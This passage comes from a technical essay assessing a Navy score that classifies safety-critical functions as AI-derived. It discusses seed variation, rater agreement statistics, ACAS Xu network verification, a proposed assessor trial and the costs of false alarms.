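Experiments with seeds show how much can change even when the developer makes no new choices. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in their seed. They tested them on ordinary pictures, on digitally degraded copies from an existing benchmark, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings:

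| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary pictures, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. With that much variation, the best and worst of 50 networks would typically be about 11 points apart. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of which networks would do well on the degraded ones.

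D'Amour and colleagues call this *underspecification*. Many different models perform equally well on the training data and the ordinary test, and the seed determines which one training produces. This problem is distinct from a gap in the data, which alone should make identically trained networks all fail in the same way, whereas these failed to different degrees.

Networks with equal scores can also give different answers. On average, two of the 50 networks disagreed on about 16% of the ordinary pictures and 51% of the ObjectNet ones. Two equally accurate recognisers could therefore cause the delivery robots to hand packages to different wrong people.

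The researchers found similar effects in medicine. Ten versions of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more in performance on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. Ten versions of a skin-condition model also differed in how well they worked on different skin types, although this evidence was weaker and some of the variation could be due to chance.

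More recent models still have this problem. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recogniser six times with different seeds, using 460 hours of recorded audiobooks. The six error rates differed by no more than 0.04 percentage points on other audiobook recordings, but by as much as 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. The version with the lowest error rate on the audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice. All six runs started from the same weights, so the differences came mostly from the order of the examples and other randomness during training.

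A developer who trains only once can't see this variation. In the same experiment, the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points between seeds, but the usual margin of error from a single run was only 1.76 points wide. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between training runs of a language model was about twice the ordinary sampling error. According to *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), developers of medical-imaging models need stronger evidence to call one model better than another once they allow for differences between seeds.

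Some models are less sensitive to the training seed. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares four methods of teaching a cheap robot arm from human demonstrations. For one method, the researchers could detect no difference between models trained with different seeds. For another, the seed affected whether the arm started moving at all. Even when the researchers tested the same trained models twice, 40 of 120 placements changed from success to failure or the reverse. A programme comparing two training runs on a physical robot should therefore first measure how much one model's results vary between repeated tests.

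These experiments varied little besides the seed. Separate companies would also choose their own images, labels and type of network, so their models would probably differ more.

### Equations with measured constants

The approximation criterion contrasts simulations with an equation that accurately represents real-world physics. But most useful equations contain measured values, and two developers will measure them slightly differently.

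The warehouse robot's stopping distance is its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration. Suppose one developer measures a deceleration of 2.0 metres per second squared and another measures 1.9 on the same dry floor. At 2 metres per second, the first predicts that the robot will stop in 1.00 metres and the second predicts 1.05. The two developers have created different statistics under the same conditions, so the answer to the reproducibility question is "yes" even for the kind of function the researchers use as a contrast.

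The obvious repair is a tolerance, so that only differences large enough to matter would count. Metrologists, who study measurement, have a standard way to do this. If independent results vary with standard deviation σ, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and 95% of such differences will be smaller than:

1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77σ

If developers' estimates of the stopping distance have a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, two estimates will usually differ by less than 5.5 centimetres. The robot's rule is to stop when an obstacle is closer than 1.3 metres, which leaves a margin of 30 centimetres, so the equation would pass easily. Ginjala and colleagues use the same formula to decide when two speech recognisers differ by more than the variation caused by their random seeds.

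A tolerance is harder to apply to a network. By the same formula, the accuracy of two of D'Amour and colleagues' networks would usually differ by less than 0.3 percentage points on ordinary pictures and by up to 6.6 points on pixelated ones. If a programme allowed a difference of one point, the networks would usually pass on ordinary pictures but could fail on pixelated ones. The programme would therefore have to test the function in the difficult conditions it will meet in use. It would also have to limit how often two networks give different answers, since networks with the same accuracy can disagree on one picture in six.

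Even a well-chosen tolerance measures only whether results agree, so it cannot show that they are correct. If two developers both ran their braking trials on a dry floor, their results would agree closely, but both would be wrong about braking on a wet floor.

The larger drawback is that assessors are supposed to score a function at the requirements stage, before training, but they can't measure variation until the developer has trained several versions. Ginjala and colleagues warn that a spread estimated from six runs is accurate only to an order of magnitude and that it changes with the training data, so a programme can't simply use a figure from somebody else's model.

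With a tolerance, the reproducibility question is a useful test of a finished function but no longer a quick screen. For scoring, an assessor would do better to ask directly whether the data came from a simulator or another program. The retraining test could be added to the later tasks, since Nagy's Task 8 already uses cross-validation, which produces several trained versions of the function. Comparing those versions on difficult inputs would take little extra work, although they would differ in their training data as well as their seeds.

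### Why 85% agreement can be poor

The same two problems, chance and the choice of test cases, affect any attempt to measure whether assessors agree. Suppose two safety engineers independently decide whether each of 100 functions is an AI Type:

| | Second engineer: yes | Second engineer: no |
|---|---|---|
| First engineer: yes | 80 | 7 |
| First engineer: no | 8 | 5 |

They agree on 85 functions, which sounds good. But the first engineer says yes to 87% of the functions and the second to 88%, so they would often agree even if neither had read the descriptions. The expected agreement by chance is:

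0.87 × 0.88 + 0.13 × 0.12 ≈ 0.78

*Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the two engineers achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.31

Kappa is 0.31 if the chance agreement isn't rounded first. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the engineers had agreed on 43 yeses and 42 noes instead, with the same 15 disagreements, kappa would be 0.70.

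The low figure reflects a real weakness. Of the 20 functions that received a "no" from at least one engineer, only five received it from both. A "no" means a function would skip the extra analysis, so whether the other 15 get that analysis depends on which engineer does the scoring.

Real data can be even more lopsided. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) compares how two people sorted 300 reports about AI incidents. For one rare category, they agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.17 because both said no to almost everything. They both chose the category for one report, and only one of them chose it for nine others. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) reports about 96% agreement on one yes-or-no label, but a Krippendorff's alpha of just 0.10. Alpha is similar to kappa but also works for larger groups of assessors.

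The volunteers in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) gave exactly the same rating 85% of the time, as the two imaginary engineers did, but their alpha was 0.75 for one set of ratings and 0.83 for the other. Their scale had several levels, and the calculation treated near misses as less serious than large disagreements. Percentage agreement alone is therefore not enough to judge a classification method.

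### How well assessors agree about hazards

No published study appears to have tested whether different assessors give the same functions the same AI Type score. Nagy and Sivapragasam give examples of scored functions but don't report that anyone else scored them independently. The closest evidence comes from other safety classifications, and much of it is discouraging.

*Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) tested the grading method in the car safety standard ISO 26262. Engineers rate how badly a failure could injure somebody, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily people could avoid the harm. A table combines these ratings into an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. A result of QM ("quality management") means the standard adds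 no special requirements.

Twelve experts worked in three groups of four. Each group graded the same two events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 kilometres per hour. The researchers reshuffled the groups after the first and third rounds, and introduced written rules for severity and controllability before the third:

| Round | Rules | Pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes when it shouldn't |
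|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Three different grades, from A to C | Three different grades, from QM to B |
| 2 | No | C, C and QM | A, A and QM |
| 3 | Yes | Three different grades | Three different grades |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | All A |

In the second round, two groups thought the pod needed the second most demanding level for a collision with a pedestrian, and the third thought it needed nothing special. The rules didn't help at first, partly because the groups filled gaps in them with their own assumptions, such as whether the collision would be head-on. The researchers hadn't written a rule for how often the situation arises because they expected every group to give it the highest rating, but the groups rated it differently too.

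The one case of full agreement is only limited evidence that the rules give reproducible results. One group still rated the possible injuries as more severe than the other two did, but the table assigned the same grade to the different ratings. By then the experts had also discussed the same two events three times, so familiarity might explain the agreement as well as the rules do. The workshop shows that large disagreements happen, but two events and three groups are too few to show how common they are.

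Ten airline accident investigators also showed low to moderate agreement when they judged the risk level and likely outcomes of 12 real events (Karanikas and Kaspers, 2016, *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*). In *Identification of Potentially Misclassified Crash Narratives using Machine Learning* (2025), the two experts who agreed most often classified only 74% of road-crash descriptions the same way.

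Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) reported better results in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*. They had 125 safety professionals sort 95 causes of real accidents into categories, and judged the method reliable. The professionals came from training workshops, and training was one factor that affected reliability. But Khastgir and colleagues read the same results as evidence of significant variation, both between people and in the same person's answers over time.

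Agreement also depends on what people are asked to judge. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four people sorted 87 requirements from the European Union's AI Act. Their overall kappa was 0.73, but for individual pairs and categories it ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. They agreed most about duties to produce documents and least about which requirements concern sources of risk specific to AI. The AI Type score involves a judgement more like the one about risk sources.

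The most relevant experiment may be a survey of the general public. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) collected 1,831 classifications from 361 Americans, who read short descriptions of real AI systems and used one of four classification schemes. Aiken counted a result as consistent if at least 65% of people chose the same answer. With the best of the three simpler schemes, people consistently classified the impact of five of the eight systems, but the autonomy of only two.

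They also struggled with technical questions. Under the most detailed scheme, they had to classify how each system's model acquired its capabilities, such as from expert knowledge or from data, and they did this consistently and correctly for only one of seven systems. They did little better on the structure of the input data, where their answers for three systems were no better than random.

This gives some support to the view that harm should be the deciding criterion, because people found harm easier to judge than data. It supports the military matrix less well, since the matrix's control categories depend on autonomy. But safety engineers know more than the general public and can question the developer, so neither conclusion is firm. Aiken also found that people did better with a summary of the scheme in front of them, and with descriptive labels such as "action" and "decision" instead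 of "high" and "medium". The same changes might help people using the Navy score.

Consistency isn't the same as accuracy. For a system that predicts drug interactions, 76% of people chose medium autonomy, while experts had chosen low.

### A trial of the score

Assessors would probably agree about the delivery robots' image recogniser, which clearly meets both criteria. They might disagree about the braking equation, which uses a measured constant, or the route planner, which uses an average speed. Nagy would count the average speed as an approximation, but an assessor working only from the 2021 wording might not.

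A trial could measure this fairly cheaply, and the choice of functions matters most. If nearly all of them were obvious yeses, kappa would be low and imprecise. For two assessors, its 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) ÷ number of functions) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the two engineers with a kappa of 0.31, the margin is 0.32, so their true agreement might be no better than chance. If half the answers had been yes, the margin for the same number of functions would be 0.14. Kappa is even less certain in small trials. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two people rated seven items, and changing one rating would have moved kappa by about 0.13.

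A reasonable trial might look like this:

- **Functions.** Use 100 safety-significant functions, with 40 likely yeses, 40 likely noes and 20 that people might dispute. Describe each on one page, including its purpose, the planned algorithm and the source and extent of the data.
- **Assessors.** Recruit 20 safety engineers who had no part in developing the score. Each scores 50 functions alone, which would take about four hours at five minutes each.
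- **Instructions.** Give ten of the engineers only the 2021 wording. Give the other ten the same wording with a page of definitions and worked examples. Each function then gets five scores from each group.
- **Repeat.** Ask everybody to score 20 of their functions again a month later, to see whether they agree with themselves.

The engineers should record each criterion separately, because two of them could give the braking equation the same total of 1 for opposite reasons.

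The main measure should be Krippendorff's alpha, because it can be calculated even when different engineers score different functions. The organisers would calculate it for each criterion and for the final yes-or-no decision, with a margin of error. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) describes a similar plan for five experts, which includes reporting how often pairs of experts fall on the same side of the threshold. Alpha above 0.80 is commonly considered strong, and alpha between 0.67 and 0.80 acceptable. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) follows this convention.

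For a safety screen, the organisers should also count the functions that most engineers flagged but at least one cleared. A programme usually has one person do the scoring, so any of these functions could go without extra analysis if the scorer happened to be someone who would clear it. Publishing the full table of answers would also be useful, because a real programme may have far fewer "no" answers than the trial, which would change alpha.

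One-page descriptions leave out the conversation with the developer, which Nagy and Sivapragasam consider a main benefit of the score. Missing information can reduce agreement. In a study where three people rated automatic emergency braking from overhead replays, the researchers suggested that one likely reason the raters disagreed was that they couldn't see the driver's view. A second stage could therefore have pairs of engineers separately interview the developers of ten real functions before scoring them.

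If the engineers agreed about sampling but not about approximation, the Navy could keep the sampling criterion and rewrite the approximation criterion. If the page of definitions removed most of the disagreement, the Navy could add it to the instructions.

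## Does the score separate functions that need extra analysis from those that do not?

A useful score must differ between functions that need extra analysis and functions that don't, as well as being consistent between assessors. Two assessors who flag every function will always agree, but their scores won't help anyone decide which functions to spend time on.

Judging whether the score separates these functions requires a standard other than the score. A reasonable one is that a function needs extra analysis if it could pass every ordinary task and still behave dangerously because of what it learned. An image recogniser meets this standard, but a thermometer's calibration doesn't, because a technician can easily check it at any temperature.

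### Scoring eight functions

Take a pressure sensor that produces a voltage. A technician applies five known pressures between 0 and 10 bar, records the voltages and fits a straight line that converts voltage to pressure. An assessor would score the line in three steps:

1. *Does it come from approximations?* No. The five measurements are real, and the sensor's response is very nearly straight.
2. *Does it come from an incomplete sample?* Yes. The sensor will meet every pressure between 0 and 10 bar, not just five of them.
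3. *What is the total?* The line scores 1, so it is an AI Type function.

The table applies the same steps to eight functions. The last column shows whether each score follows from the Navy researchers' examples or is inferred from the wording of the criteria. Another assessor might dispute the inferred scores.

| Function | Approximations? | Incomplete sample? | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
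| Image recogniser trained on rendered pictures | Yes, the pictures are synthetic | Yes, they can't show every scene | 2 | Example from Nagy and Sivapragasam |
| Linear sensor calibration | No, if the response is nearly straight | Yes, a few measured points | 1 | Sampling point follows from their regression-line example; the rest is inferred |
| Navigation filter with noise settings tuned from test data | Yes, a few settings stand in for the real noise | Yes, a few test runs | 2 | Inferred |
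| Aerodynamic lookup table from wind-tunnel runs | Yes, a scale model stands in for the aircraft | Yes, a few speeds and angles | 2 | Inferred |
| Decision tree elicited from experts | No, unless it uses words such as "high" for numbers | Yes, experts discuss only some cases | 1 | Example from Nagy's 2022 version |
| Hand-written control law | No, it is an equation from physics | No, unless somebody tunes it on trials | 0 | Inferred |
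| Large pretrained language model | Depends on whether its training text included machine-written text | Yes, nobody can collect every request | 1 or 2 | Inferred |
| ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks | Depends on the status of the table they copy | Depends on the population | 0 to 2 | Inferred |

Only the control law clearly scores 0, and it could easily score 1. A simple control law might set a motor's force to a constant multiplied by the distance from the target. The score is 0 if an engineer calculates the constant from the robot's mass, but 1 if the engineer tries six values on a test track and keeps the best, because the trials are an incomplete sample.

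Nagy and Sivapragasam score only candidates for machine learning, so an assessor would skip the calibration, the filter, the wind-tunnel table and the control law. Excluding them removes most of the false alarms. The score would then flag all four remaining functions, except possibly ACAS Xu.

### ACAS Xu: a complete table and an imperfect copy

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, part of a family that the Federal Aviation Administration has been developing. It uses seven values, including the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft (the "intruder"). It recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict", which means no turn is necessary.

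The recommendations come from a table of scores. To build it, engineers modelled how two aircraft might move, and a program used the model to score each possible turn at every point on a grid of situations. Engineers then thinned the table by a factor of 180, but it still had 120 million grid points and took up more than two gigabytes, too much for the older computers on many aircraft. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a neural network on the whole thinned table, which reduced it to 2.4 megabytes.

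The training set appears to be the whole population here, which is rare. Even so, the network's recommendation differed from the table's at 2.02% of the grid points, or about 2.4 million examples from its own training data.

In 1.5 million simulated encounters with noisy sensors, the network had about 1.3 near mid-air collisions per 10,000, compared with 1.5 for the table. Julian and colleagues later replaced it with 45 smaller networks that ran faster.

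Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that 1.5 million simulations could not prove the absence of faults, so they used *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a rule holds for every input in a range. Each of the 45 networks has 300 units, and each unit either passes on its sum or replaces it with zero. Once each unit is fixed to one of these two options, the network reduces to linear equations that a computer can solve. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to try, so their program splits the problem into cases only when it has to. The program searches for an input that breaks the rule, and if none exists, the rule also holds between the grid points.

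They checked ten rules:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| The "clear of conflict" score stays within a limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" never gets the worst score in similar conditions | Proved for 1 network, broken by 35 |
| The network never reports "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead (two rules) | Each proved for 42 networks |
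| Six rules that each concern one network | Four proved, one broken, one without an answer in time |

The developers accepted the 35 violations because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice. The violation in the last row was a real disagreement with the table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the researchers said retraining would address it. *DeepSafe* (2017), however, reports that ACAS Xu experts dismissed the errors it found in one network as borderline cases.

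Whether two aircraft miss each other depends on a series of recommendations and on how the aircraft respond, so a rule about one recommendation doesn't prove that they will. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) included the aircraft's motion and proved two simplified, open-source systems safe. The proof for the horizontal system assumed that both aircraft flew at fixed speeds.

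Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, let the speeds vary and analysed the 45 original networks. They usually found a near mid-air collision in less than a minute, even with perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flew straight. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the network turned it back. Random simulation rarely finds such cases. With the two aircraft at different heights, their simulations produced about one collision in every 21 million encounters.

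In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber and colleagues (2024) analysed eight related networks that recommend climbing or descending. For intruders in level flight, they proved two of the networks safe and found thousands of unsafe regions in each of the other six.

Each proof holds only under its own assumptions about speeds and manoeuvres, so these results conflict less than they seem to. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses the ACAS Xu verification as an example and requires developers to show that such assumptions are valid.

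Some of the networks' faults may come from the lookup tables they copy. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) checked the ten rules on the tables, which come in five parts, one for each possible previous recommendation. Four of the rules failed for at least one part, so a network that copied the tables perfectly would have failed them too.

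Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks matched at least 92% of the "clear of conflict" entries but only 57% to 70% of the entries that call for a turn. The networks may have been trained on a different version of the tables, since Boniol and colleagues' tables have about 450 million entries and Julian and colleagues' have 120 million, so the low agreement on turns is not necessarily alarming.

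### What counts as the population

Real aircraft don't stay on grid points. In an open-source version of the system, the directions in the table are nine degrees apart, so neighbouring grid points are nearly 8,000 feet apart when the intruder is 50,000 feet away. Between grid points, the original table uses the nearest point, but the networks calculate their own answers.

A developer can limit a network's possible inputs to the points on a grid by rounding every measurement to the nearest grid value before it reaches the network, as Jia and Rinard (2021) propose in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*. Their network can then receive only 860,672 different inputs, and a computer ran all of them in less than a second. The rounding doesn't change any of the network's weights.

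The score for ACAS Xu therefore depends on two choices:

| | Inputs rounded to the grid | Inputs between grid points allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Table treated as the correct answer | 0 | 1 |
| Table treated as the output of an approximate model | 1 | 2 |

The bottom row is the better reading, because the table came from a model of flight. But a contractor could defend the 0. The training data would be complete, and another developer with the same model and grid would calculate the same table, so the answer to the reproducibility question would be "no".

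Jia and Rinard's two networks disagreed with their table on 1.5% and 3.1% of its entries, but with a score of 0, they would have gone through the ordinary process. Having the complete population made these errors easy to find, but someone still had to look for them.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, later used the complete table to store a correction for every grid point that a network gets wrong. Their networks for horizontal turns were right at 99.65% of about 2.15 million grid points, so roughly 7,500 points needed corrections. With the corrections, the networks match the table at every grid point, but this doesn't guarantee that advice for the nearest grid point is safe at the aircraft's actual position.

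*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) describes another repair, which changes any output that breaks a safety rule. The repair guarantees that all 45 networks satisfy the rules that apply to them, but satisfying those rules may not prevent every collision.

Boniol and colleagues provide some support for the Navy researchers' view that a complete table doesn't need machine learning. They turned each part of the table into a diagram of yes-or-no questions, which reduced the table from 944 megabytes to less than 3 and reproduced every recommendation exactly. However, the diagrams don't store the scores behind the recommendations, and ACAS Xu needs those scores when there are several intruders.

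### Pretrained language models

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. "Pretrained" means someone, often another company, has already trained it on a very large collection of text. The delivery robots' developer might use one to turn a commander's typed order into a route.

The sampling criterion applies because nobody can collect every order a commander might type. The approximation criterion is harder to judge because the supplier may have trained the model partly on text generated by other models, and the buyer may have no way to find out.

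A developer could also try to avoid both points. Nagy and Sivapragasam ask how the algorithm *will be* developed, but the supplier has already developed this one, so if the robots' developer only writes instructions for the model, they could claim to have built nothing from data. The assessor should reject this argument and count the supplier's training data too.

Even the correct score leads to tasks that don't fit. Several of Nagy's fourteen tasks involve counting features in the training set, which the developer can't do without access to it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Pentagon's AI office, the research organisation MITRE and Johns Hopkins University, treats the origin of the training data as one kind of evidence among several. It also suggests additional documents on how a developer will limit a generative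 model. For the robots, ordinary code could reject any route that leaves an approved map, and this would work even if nobody knew what data the model had been trained on.

### False alarms and misses

The score can wrongly flag conventional functions that engineers already know how to check, such as the sensor calibration. It can also miss learned functions that need extra analysis, such as a network trained on a complete table.

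The false alarms have some use, because it is sensible to ask which pressures the technician measured or whether the wind tunnel covered steep climbs. But some of the tasks that follow cannot be done. For example, a calibration line has no classes, so nobody can make a confusion matrix for it.

An invented example shows how false alarms can add up. Suppose a programme has 200 candidate functions, of which 60 need extra analysis, and the score flags 190:

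| | Needs extra analysis | Doesn't need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 130 | 190 |
| Cleared | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The score flags all 60 functions that need extra analysis, so a programme could safely trust its ten clearances. But it clears only 7% of the 140 functions that don't need extra analysis. Only 32% of its 190 flags are correct, compared with 30% if a programme flagged all 200 functions without scoring them.

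There is good reason for such a broad screen, because the hazard analysis has already removed the functions that can't contribute to an accident. Every function left could hurt somebody or cause damage. Suppose extra analysis costs $10,000 per function, and a narrower screen would save $1 million by avoiding 100 false alarms but miss one function that needs the work. A catastrophic accident can mean a loss of $10 million, so the broad screen is cheaper if the missed function has more than a one-in-ten chance of causing such a loss. If the accident could kill someone, many people would accept the extra cost at a much lower probability.

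This defence assumes that the programme has time to analyse everything it flags. If the full analysis takes ten days per function, the 130 false alarms take 1,300 working days, or about six years for one engineer. A programme with 600 days could give the 60 functions that need the work ten days each, but if it spreads that time over all 190 flagged functions, each gets about three. A broad screen can therefore cause misses later, because nobody has time to examine the dangerous functions properly.

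### A combined rule

A programme could keep the broad screen but stop using it to decide how much work to do. Severity and control would determine the amount of work through the criticality index, as they do for ordinary software. The origin of the data would determine which tasks to do:

| What the assessor learns about the data | Main task |
|---|---|
| A simulator or another program produced some of it | Compare results on matched real and synthetic cases |
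| It is real but covers only part of the population | Test on a new random sample from use, with extra cases from rare conditions |
| It covers every possible input | Run every input and check the answer |
| It covers a grid over continuous inputs | Run every grid point, then check what happens in between |
| The supplier won't or can't describe it | Test without relying on the training data, and limit what the outputs can do |
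| There is none | Do the ordinary tasks |

More than one row can apply. The third and fourth rows cover the functions that the score is most likely to miss, including ACAS Xu, because under these rows a function with complete data still gets a task, though a different one.

This division fits the Navy researchers' finding that machine learning doesn't change a function's severity, control category or index. It also resembles Kapusta and colleagues' approach, in which the acceptable risk determines how much confidence people need and the developer chooses suitable methods to provide it.

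The score alone classes the sensor calibration as an AI Type function, like the image recogniser. Under the combined rule, a calibration with an index of 4 might need only an afternoon's check at ten new pressures. If the same sensor controlled a valve that could kill someone, the technician would also repeat the check at different temperatures and after months of use.

The combined rule would flag about as many functions as the score does, so it wouldn't improve the 32%, but it would reduce the time spent on false alarms. If 100 of the 130 had low criticality and took two days each, and the other 30 still took ten days each, the total would fall from 1,300 days to 500.

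The rule depends heavily on the index, which is a weakness. In the workshop on the driverless pod, groups of experts gave the same hazard very different grades. A similar disagreement about the index could leave a dangerous function with only two days of work. Someone would also have to write the task list for each index. A programme could try the rule on functions it has already analysed in full and count how many of the known faults the shorter lists would have found.
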